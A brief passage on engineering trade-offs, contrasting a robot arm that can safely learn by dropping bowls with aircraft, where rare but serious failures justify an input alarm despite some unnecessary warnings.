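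The choice therefore depends largely on how much harm a failure does. A robot arm can drop three bowls to learn that it can't grasp them, because dropping them does little harm. Aircraft failures are rare and serious, so an input alarm is worth having even if some of its warnings are unnecessary, provided that the plane can stop safely.
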